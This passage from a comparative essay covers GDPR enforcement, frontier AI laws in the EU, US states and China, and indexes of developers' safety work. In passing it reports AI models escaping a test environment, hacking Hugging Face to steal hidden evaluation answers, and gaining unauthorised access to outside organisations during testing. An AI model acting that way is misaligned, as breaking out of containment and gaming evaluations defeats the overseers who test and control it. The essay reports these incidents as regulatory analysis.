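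The book is good evidence that the strictness of a law does not determine how seriously a company takes privacy, but weaker evidence that markets make practice alike. German, French and Spanish companies sold in the same European market under national laws based on the same 1995 directive, yet their privacy officers had quite different jobs. National institutions still mattered, although the differences between countries did not follow the usual contrast between Europe and America.

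Bamberger and Mulligan sought out privacy officers with a reputation as leaders in their field, so the average German and American company may have been less impressive and less alike. They relied on the officers' accounts of their own work and did not measure how companies handled data, and a company with a powerful privacy officer can still collect far more data than it needs.

### One regulation, many regulators

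The GDPR replaced separate national laws with a single text, but each member state has its own authority to enforce it. By September 2022, according to Johnson, these authorities had published 1,279 fines worth about €2 billion. Spain had issued 496 of them, Italy 181 and Germany 115, but Luxembourg (€746 million), Ireland (€649 million) and France (€272 million) accounted for more than 80% of the total value.

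These figures do not show which authorities are strictest. Under an arrangement called the one-stop shop, a multinational company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its European headquarters. Amazon is based in Luxembourg, while Meta and Google are based in Ireland, so those two countries' authorities handle the cases in which fines can be very large. A single decision can also change the totals substantially. In May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, equal to more than half of the total that all the authorities had imposed by the previous September. And authorities can act without fining anyone, as the British one usually did.

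Several studies that Johnson reviews use a better measure, a 2008 European Commission survey that asked organisations handling personal data whether their national authority was stricter than others in the EU. Germany and Sweden ranked as the strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece as the most lenient. The GDPR later had larger effects in the countries with stricter reputations, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income. This evidence isn't circular, because the survey took place ten years before the GDPR took effect. It suggests that national differences in enforcement can persist under a common legal text, although they may reflect budgets as much as habits.

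Authorities also interpret the same words differently. In a paper on the economic effects of the GDPR, Decarolis and Firullo argue that this creates uncertainty and fragments the EU's single market. Some authorities have also lost patience with the one-stop shop. The French authority fined Google and Meta under France's own privacy law, even though Ireland's authority was the lead regulator for both.

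The one-stop shop gives companies a reason to settle where they expect the authority to be weak, which is the first step in a race to the bottom. Companies can also change which of their legal entities serves their users. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook made its American company, instead of its European subsidiary, the legal provider of its service in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Some commentators thought it wanted to prevent European authorities from handling those users' complaints. Investors also responded, making 26% fewer venture capital deals with European technology companies after the law took effect. But these business responses do not show that any government loosened its rules as a result, which a race to the bottom also requires.

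### Governments that copied the law

Legal texts have converged much more clearly than company practice. Johnson cites a count of 162 countries with data privacy laws in early 2023, 42 more than in 2017. Many of the newer laws resemble the GDPR. Companies may have lobbied for them, as the California effect would predict, but governments also have their own reason to copy the EU's rules, because the EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. By mid-2023 it had approved fourteen.

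*Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz 2019) questions the conventional view that the EU acts alone, through its market power, as the "world's privacy cop". *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran 2019) also rejects a simple explanation based on powerful states, and credits networks of individual campaigners and experts with spreading privacy law. It notes that Europe's example failed to produce similar American legislation for over two decades. The European market was large throughout, so its size cannot explain why California passed a broad privacy law in 2018 rather than in 1998.

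### Which of the five conditions did the work

The EU already had demanding privacy rules before 2018, but strict rules were not enough. Johnson notes that some were so weakly enforced that companies could get away with ignoring them. The GDPR added much larger fines and a wider reach over foreign companies. Since websites changed abruptly when it took effect, regulatory capacity and immobile consumers probably explain most of the change. The larger fines and wider reach took effect on the same day, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The rebound on websites suggests that regulatory capacity also has to include a willingness to use the new powers.

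Market size seems to have worked mainly as a threshold. Europe was valuable enough that most large foreign companies stayed and gave European users at least some extra protection, although some websites blocked Europeans instead. Among the companies that stayed, those with a larger share of European visitors did not clearly give Americans more protection. But that comparison covered only 70 sites, so Frankenreiter could have missed a moderate effect.

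The condition that companies cannot split their products mostly did not hold for data protection. A company can detect roughly where a website visitor is and show a different policy or load fewer trackers, which is much easier than building two versions of a car. The GDPR therefore changed how foreign companies treated Europeans far more than how they treated everyone else. Customers' trust and the influence of compliance staff explain many of the exceptions at least as well as cost does. Strict rules in a large market can leave practice elsewhere mostly unchanged if companies can cheaply offer each country a different version, and this applies to AI models as much as to websites.

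## How far AI rules differ in substance and enforcement

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did so to cheat on an evaluation by stealing the hidden answers, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). California's AI safety law did not cover the hack (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Lawyers doubted that the EU's AI Act covered it either, although Europe and America are said to regulate technology in opposite ways.

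### The duties side by side

The table shows what the main rules require of a company that trains a leading model and offers it to the public. Many of the European and American entries follow *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

| | European Union | California | New York | China |
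|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | AI Act, with the Code of Practice as one way to comply | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Interim measures of 2023 and standard GB/T 45654-2025 |
| Testing before release | The company evaluates the model; the Code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | The company assesses catastrophic risk by its own published method | As in California | The company tests the service against fixed pass marks, and officials can test it too |
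| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the company files a security assessment |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Within hours, under general cybersecurity rules |
| Disclosure | Mainly to the regulator | Mainly to the public, with redactions | Mainly to the public, with redactions | To the regulator, which publishes a list of registered services |
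| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Refused registration or suspension, with fines under other laws |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office | The national internet regulator and its provincial offices |

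The United States has no column because it has no federal AI statute. States have instead passed 150 laws out of nearly 1,200 bills, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), though few of these laws concern frontier models. The Trump administration has opposed such state laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered a task force to challenge them in court.

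The US government has still intervened in AI without a new statute. CSIS reports that five leading developers have agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release, and that a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for pre-release access. On 12 June the government also used existing export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. That was a drastic step for a supposedly market-driven government.

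Other countries fit the three labels poorly. Britain has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers, much as the American centre does. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that sets no fines and relies on guidance and cooperation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is broad like the EU's but caps fines at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

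### Which models the rules cover

The EU's heaviest duties apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. California's full duties start at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU threshold, and apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has adopted the same test.

The EU's lower threshold covers many more models than California's. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the Californian threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The EU's duties would therefore apply to about eighteen models and California's to three, all from OpenAI or xAI. Both counts are probably too low, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used.

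California's threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law. The drafters of the AI Act also used it as a benchmark.

China has no such threshold. Its rules depend on whether the public can use a service and whether it could influence public opinion, so a small company with a popular chatbot may have to register, while a company that uses a larger model only internally does not.

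### Who tests the model

The AI Act lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice calls for them, but a developer can do without if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The texts do not match what the regulatory labels alone would suggest, which is that Europe insists on independent testing while the United States trusts its companies.

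Illinois has a stricter audit rule than California or New York. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Legislators in California and New York considered similar requirements but removed them before the bills became law. In New York, they did so after fierce opposition. California only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

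An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone well beyond the AI Act. It required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and it placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so developers never had to comply with it, but its passage shows what Californian legislators were willing to require. That fits poorly with the view that lasting national habits decide how strict a country is, because EU governments were reluctant to regulate frontier developers at all when they negotiated the AI Act.

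China relies on officials rather than auditors. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had registered 346 services through this pre-release filing.

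The standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, describes the assessment. It is officially a recommendation, though a company that wants to register has little choice but to follow it. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine.

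A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and try a sample of at least 1,000 on the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which it should answer. The third set covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making the model avoid those subjects altogether.

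California's SB 53 sets no pass mark for safety. A developer violates the law if it fails to publish a framework, makes a false statement about its risks or does not follow its own framework, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of danger. The Chinese standard is much more precise, but its 90% pass rate is not necessarily demanding, because the company writes the test questions itself.

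The label "state-led" fits these chatbot rules better than it fits China's milder framework for agents, which leaves lower-risk uses to self-assessment. One might have expected the rules for agents to be stricter, because agents can act on their mistakes.

### An incident between the laws

The EU's Code gives a developer 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. California's deadline is therefore shorter in an emergency, but for most other events on the European list it allows more time or, in many cases, doesn't require a report.

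The Hugging Face hack shows why the definitions matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The hack involved the theft of test answers and injured nobody, so it did not meet that condition. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

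The AI Act has a broader definition of a serious incident but exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this exemption places testing outside the Act. The opposing argument is that a developer has to assess a model's risks before anyone outside can be harmed, so an escape during internal tests may show that the assessment failed. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that Europe had learned of the hack from a corporate blog. China's interim measures have a similar gap, because they do not apply to research or to services not offered to the Chinese public.

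All three regimes focus on models once they reach users. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But it did not require OpenAI to report an actual escape.

### What the omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The delay applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, assesses borrowers or helps the police. The deadline for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products such as toys and medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to slow preparation in the member states and the late arrival of the technical standards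 that companies need to show compliance.

Frontier developers' duties did not change, and the AI Office's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026 as planned. According to the law firm Cooley, the omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying model. This avoids some of the problems the GDPR's one-stop shop caused.

The omnibus made one part of the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators that lack adequate safeguards if such output is reasonably foreseeable. Legislators added it because so many people were already using AI this way. They were therefore responding to an existing harm, which is supposedly the American approach. The EU meanwhile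 postponed the most anticipatory part of the Act, its duties for whole categories of systems that might cause harm.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office used its new powers quickly but has not yet punished any frontier developer. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies in early December, but a spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

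Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had only 36 people when these powers took effect. In the months before, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some of those models, including Mythos.

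Because of this shortage, the AI Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argues that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Enforcement by member states is further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for the Act, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper *Yicai*.

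California also depends on developers' own accounts. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have the power to check their claims. A developer that publishes no framework is easy to catch, but it is much harder for an attorney general to prove that a developer did not follow a well-written framework.

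China has the clearest record of official action, though mostly against small targets. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents. Many were unregistered services or tools for purposes such as "undressing" people in photographs. Officials can also use the filing system to press a company before launch, when a refusal leaves no public record. A count of penalties would therefore underestimate Chinese enforcement, much as a count of prosecutions would have underestimated the influence of British pollution inspectors.

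### A shared baseline or two styles

CSIS and a group of political scientists have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about these rules. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers should write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models' dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find.

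This is strong evidence of a common vocabulary but weaker evidence of common practice. CSIS mainly recorded whether each text contained a measure, so a vague duty counted as much as a precise one. For example, California requires a developer to publish its framework on its website, while the EU's Code requires it to send the full version to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce a risk. Both count as transparency, but the EU's rule may leave an outside researcher with only a summary, or nothing, to read.

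The choice of frameworks also made agreement more likely. All nine were about frontier safety from the start, six came from one country and two from the industry, and none came from China. They were also not independent, since CSIS notes that many of the same companies, campaigners and academics helped shape them. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. CSIS thinks this shared influence explains the similarity better than a Brussels effect does. This is convincing because one of the most influential early documents was Biden's executive order.

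In *A question of style?*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) examine AI regulation as a whole rather than frontier safety alone. They find that the EU tries to anticipate risks and control them with one comprehensive set of rules, while the United States legislates sector by sector or once a specific risk is clear. They judge the American approach more stringent in practice because it is easier to enforce, and argue that states can learn from one another's experience more easily than the EU can revise its single law.

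A weaker rule can be stricter in practice if it is more likely to be enforced. Suppose a developer earns €20 billion a year. The largest possible fine is then €600 million under the AI Act, against about €1 million for a violation in California. Suppose also that the chance of receiving that fine is one in a thousand in Europe and four in five in California. The expected fine is then €600,000 in Europe and €800,000 in California, so the smaller fine is the better deterrent if the chances really are that different.

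Nobody yet knows what those chances are for frontier developers. *A Question of (Regulatory) Style?*, in which Harcourt and her co-authors first presented the work, stressed that much would depend on how the EU implemented and enforced the AI Act. Enforcement of the Act's frontier duties began only in August 2026, so there was almost no record to support a firmer judgment. A duty can also be easy to enforce because it requires little, as with California's rule that developers publish a framework.

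Comparing one European law with every American one would also be misleading. Sun (2026) reports in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*, a review based on a global tracker, that privacy, data protection and cybersecurity law dominate the enforcement of AI rules worldwide. If American consumer and sector laws count towards American stringency, the GDPR should count towards Europe's.

The two studies mostly do not conflict, because one compares the texts of frontier rules and the other compares how whole systems regulate and enforce. They do conflict on the frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois legislated against catastrophes that had not happened, the anticipatory style that Harcourt and her colleagues attribute to the EU. Their account of the American style therefore seems to fit most AI regulation better than it fits the rules on the most capable models.

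### What counts as the danger

The regimes differ most in the harms that their rules are meant to prevent. The table applies them to four invented failures.

| What the system does | European Union | California's SB 53 | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives useful help with a biological weapon | Covered as a systemic risk | Covered as a catastrophic risk | Not one of the 31 listed risks, though content promoting terrorism is |
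| Rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity | Covered by the high-risk duties from December 2027 | Not covered | Covered if the service is open to the public, since discrimination is a listed group |
| Manipulates voters on a large scale | Covered as a systemic risk | Not covered unless it leads to mass casualties or huge losses | Covered mainly as false or politically harmful content |
| Criticises the ruling party | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in the first group of risks |

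SB 53 applies only to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The EU's law covers these catastrophes too, but adds violations of fundamental rights and harm to property or the environment, which fits the law's origins in product safety rules. China's rules start from the control of information. A separate Chinese safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is not binding.

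These priorities match the familiar labels better than the strictness of the rules does. They also partly depend on which law a researcher selects. Other American laws prohibit discrimination in hiring, so Americans don't necessarily ignore the subject just because SB 53 doesn't address it. Similarly, China's lack of a binding frontier law doesn't show that its officials are unconcerned about biological weapons. It is safest to treat the contrast as a difference in what each government chose to put in its rules for AI models.

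Developers also have to convince different people in each jurisdiction. In the EU, they mainly submit documents to a specialised regulator, and the public may never see these in full. In California, they publish their reasoning, so journalists, researchers and rivals can look for broken promises, and the attorney general can sue. Illinois adds a professional auditor to these checks. In China, developers have to satisfy the internet regulator before launch, with test results on subjects the state has chosen.

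This resembles Jasanoff's account of genetically modified crops, but here the form of proof also varies within the United States, and the differences between California and Illinois arose within a single year. A developer that sells in all these places may need a confidential report for the European Union, a public framework for California, an audit for Illinois and a bank of test questions for China, all for the same model.

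## Whether AI developers in different countries do different safety work

Nine leading Chinese AI companies released 857 models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of these releases, only nine of which had such results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the count.

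The nine companies include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models compete with American ones worldwide. The count could mean that Chinese developers test their models much less than American developers do, or that they test privately and show the results to officials instead of the public. In the second case, a measure based on published documents would reflect whom a company wants to convince rather than how carefully it works.

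### What a count of releases leaves out

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its 3.6% figure cannot show a difference between countries. The gap would be large if American developers published results for 90% of their releases, but small if they did so for 5%. To measure it, someone would have to apply the same rule to American and European releases.

Counting each release separately can also mislead. Suppose a company releases a new model in ten sizes and publishes thorough safety tests of only the largest. It has tested the version most likely to be dangerous, but its rate is 10%. A company that offers a single model on its own servers and publishes the same tests has a rate of 100%. Developers of open-weight models often release many sizes to suit different machines, so this method would probably make them look bad in any country. The period also begins more than a year before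 ChatGPT came out, when few developers anywhere published safety results for each model.

The timing of the results is harder to excuse, because 22 of the 31 releases with results got them only after launch. That matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* makes this argument about V3.2, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released without making clear whether it had tested it for safety. The article says that V3.2 is probably too weak to be dangerous, but that some later model will be dangerous, and only testing before release can reveal which one.

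### Agents from China and elsewhere

A better comparison needs the same questions applied to companies from several countries. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents and covers 45 fields of information about each. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, while half of all developers in the index had one.

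Five agents are too few to support a firm conclusion. If every developer had a 50% chance of publishing a framework, about 19% of groups of five developers would include at most one that had published one. Developers in general also disclosed little about safety. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents.

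The researchers wrote "none found" when they could find no public information, and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The index therefore measures how much developers disclose and can't establish how much safety work they do.

### Nine companies graded by the same panel

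The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more kinds of safety work. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a survey to fill gaps. Seven outside experts graded the companies, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

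The table groups the companies by country. The overall scores are the institute's own. The other rows are averages of its letter grades, converted to points from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. These averages are approximate because a company can score slightly above zero and still get an F.

| | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Mistral (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
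| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Existential safety (plans for controlling far more capable AI) | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0 |

Country clearly matters to the overall score. The American average is 1.04 points above the Chinese average, and the American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 pairings of an American with a Chinese company. Country accounts for 53% of the variation among the nine scores, by the same calculation as for the pulp mills. Randomly sorting the companies into groups of the same sizes would give 25% on average.

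However, the gap between two American companies, Anthropic (2.66) and xAI (0.65), is almost twice as large as the gap between the national averages. Most of the American lead comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without them, the American average would be about 1, not far above China's. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had already found a substantial gap between these three companies and a lower tier that mixed American and Chinese ones. Two American companies also moved in opposite directions between the editions, with Meta rising from sixth place to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh.

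The averages also depend on how one assigns a company to a country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but counts as American here because Google owns it. Europe's average, the lowest in the table, is Mistral's score alone. If Google DeepMind counted as European, Europe's average would rise from 0.33 to 1.17 and overtake China's.

Whether a company answered the survey predicts its score slightly better than its country does. The five companies that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the first five places, and the four that did not (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the last four. Dividing the companies into just these two groups accounts for 61% of the variation in scores. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions about safety, but not answering also directly lowers a company's score, because answering is itself one of the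 indicators.

### What the leading companies do

The index describes some of the work behind the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which follow harmful requests instead of refusing them. This matters because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to, which would help an attacker who gets past the refusal. The three companies also let outsiders test their models, and they pay people who report flaws.

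xAI is American too, but one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including no data on whether its model could do AI research. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral in this domain.

Even the leading companies left out important steps. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. None of the nine companies ran one on its flagship model, and almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its model was in broad use inside the company before outsiders finished testing it, so those tests could not protect against an accident during that time.

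The gap between American and Chinese companies nearly disappears in the current harms domain, which relies less on companies' accounts of their own work because it includes benchmark results and reported incidents. The smaller gap is consistent with Chinese companies doing more work than they publish, but other explanations are possible. American grades were lowered by several widely reported scandals involving American products, such as the sexualised images of minors that users made with xAI's chatbot. Products with more users in English-speaking countries also attract more lawsuits and attention from the journalists whose reports the institute collected.

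Some of the other domains favour companies with a Western audience. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company joined a voluntary scheme, such as reporting to the G7, signing the EU's Code of Practice or answering the institute's survey. China isn't a member of the G7. The institute tried to reduce this bias by giving the reviewers an explanation of Chinese law, and one of the seven reviewers works in Beijing. The institute concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings on frameworks and governance largely reflected their regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership, so the panel gave them some credit for work that the state requires.

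### Safety frameworks and their contents

All five American companies in the index have published a safety framework, and none of the other four has. This is the sharpest national divide in any of these measures. But two companies outside the index, Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, have also published frameworks, so the divide isn't between the United States and everyone else.

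Knowing that a company has a safety framework tells you little about how good the framework is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, about half of Anthropic's score.

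Companies differ even more on single criteria. One criterion is having a senior executive responsible for risk, as banks commonly do. Anthropic scored 75% on this and Microsoft 25%, although both are American, and the median score was zero. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Other companies had already made each of those commitments, so a low score is hard to explain by what was possible at the time.

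The scores measure promises, which companies can change. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets its leaders overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. Publishing a framework lets outsiders notice such changes, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will follow it.

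Mistral might lack a public framework partly because it isn't writing for the public. It has signed the Code of Practice, which does not require it to publish its full framework, so it could have one that the public has never seen. But Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also promised to publish a framework when they signed the commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, which makes it hard for either to say that the public was never its audience. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled its commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

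Companies' general disclosure about their models shows no clear national pattern. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 scored companies out of 100 on what they revealed about their data, computing power, risks and users. IBM scored 95, while two other American companies, xAI and Midjourney, each scored 14. China's DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, and France's Mistral scored 18, all within the American range. The index covers many kinds of openness that have little to do with safety, so it is weaker evidence about safety work than the other measures. It is still evidence against the idea that American companies are open by habit.

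### The case that Chinese companies test less

Several analysts think the documents are missing because developers haven't done the safety work. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it released V3.2, and that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. The post treats these as gaps in practice that the Chinese government could close, since it already has the tools to make safety frameworks compulsory.

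People inside China's AI industry have said similar things. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a major AI conference in Shanghai, reports that China's frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than a research priority. Several people there argued that American limits on computing power leave these companies with less of it for testing. If so, the difference comes more from scarcity and American export policy than from Chinese attitudes. But people who want the limits lifted have a reason to make this argument, and a company with limited computing power can still choose to use more of it for testing and less for training.

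The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, said in an interview that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Zhang said the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting to the government". *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reported these remarks. They partly support both sides of the dispute, because they confirm that companies report to officials but also mean that a company can meet its obligations without repeatedly attacking its own model.

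### The case that they test privately

SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies could have run tests without publishing them, China Economic Review reports. Companies have almost certainly tested their public chatbots, because the filing required before release includes testing. It is therefore very unlikely that Chinese companies left 813 models untested, which is what the count implies if read literally.

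The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, provides the clearest example of results that outsiders cannot use. In July 2025 it released safety assessments of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". According to ChinAI, CAICT anonymised most of its results. For example, it reported that the rate of harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it, but did not name the model.

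Results like these would not count in a survey of published results for specific models, because readers can't match them to a release. They would also do little to help customers choose between models. But the developer and officials may still learn which of the developer's models did badly. American companies typically publish a system card that names the model, and accept that critics will quote the worst parts.

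CAICT's tests still differ from a developer's own checks before release. In 2026 it invited companies to register for an assessment in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register, and summer tests can't catch a problem in a model released in October. The tests show that a state-linked body examines Chinese models, but they provide little evidence of the companies' own safety work.

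Chinese officials began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark covers concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). If companies come to rely on it, Chinese testing may become more thorough even if they publish no more than they do now.

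### Chinese research on catastrophic risks

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. Most Chinese companies have not published one. AI Frontiers describes the framework as a detailed process for monitoring and managing these risks, and adds that the two organisations also published test results that built on the best international practice.

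The laboratory's researchers assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a roughly 100-page report. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, observed that they worried about much the same dangers as Western researchers and reached similar findings, despite the two countries' different political systems. Concordia AI now runs its own risk-monitoring platform. In May 2026 it reported there that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

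This work rules out some explanations for the companies' silence. Chinese researchers know how to test for catastrophic risks, and the state does not forbid them to publish the results. A company in Hangzhou could hire the same people and follow the same framework. The laboratory and the companies therefore differ greatly despite being in the same country, much as Anthropic and xAI do.

The laboratory is an unusual case, however, because it can publish bad results about other organisations' models with little risk to itself. A company that publishes a bad result about its own model may lose customers or attract regulators' attention. This commercial risk may explain why a company stays silent, but American companies face it too, and some have apparently decided that customers, employees and legislators will reward openness.

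### Which dangers the private tests cover

Both explanations are probably right, but about different dangers. Chinese companies test for the risks on the official filing list and show the results to the state, and public indexes miss much of that work. Asia Society found that Chinese authorities still focus mainly on information security and what AI systems say. The list does not include help with biological weapons, so a company can pass its assessment without testing for it.

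Reporting to the state is a weak explanation for why Chinese companies have published few results from tests for catastrophic risks. Nobody has shown that officials require such tests before release. The companies may run them voluntarily without publishing the results, but the simpler explanation is that most of them do less of this work than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The same is probably true of Mistral and, in part, of xAI, so a purely Chinese habit of secrecy does not explain the pattern well.

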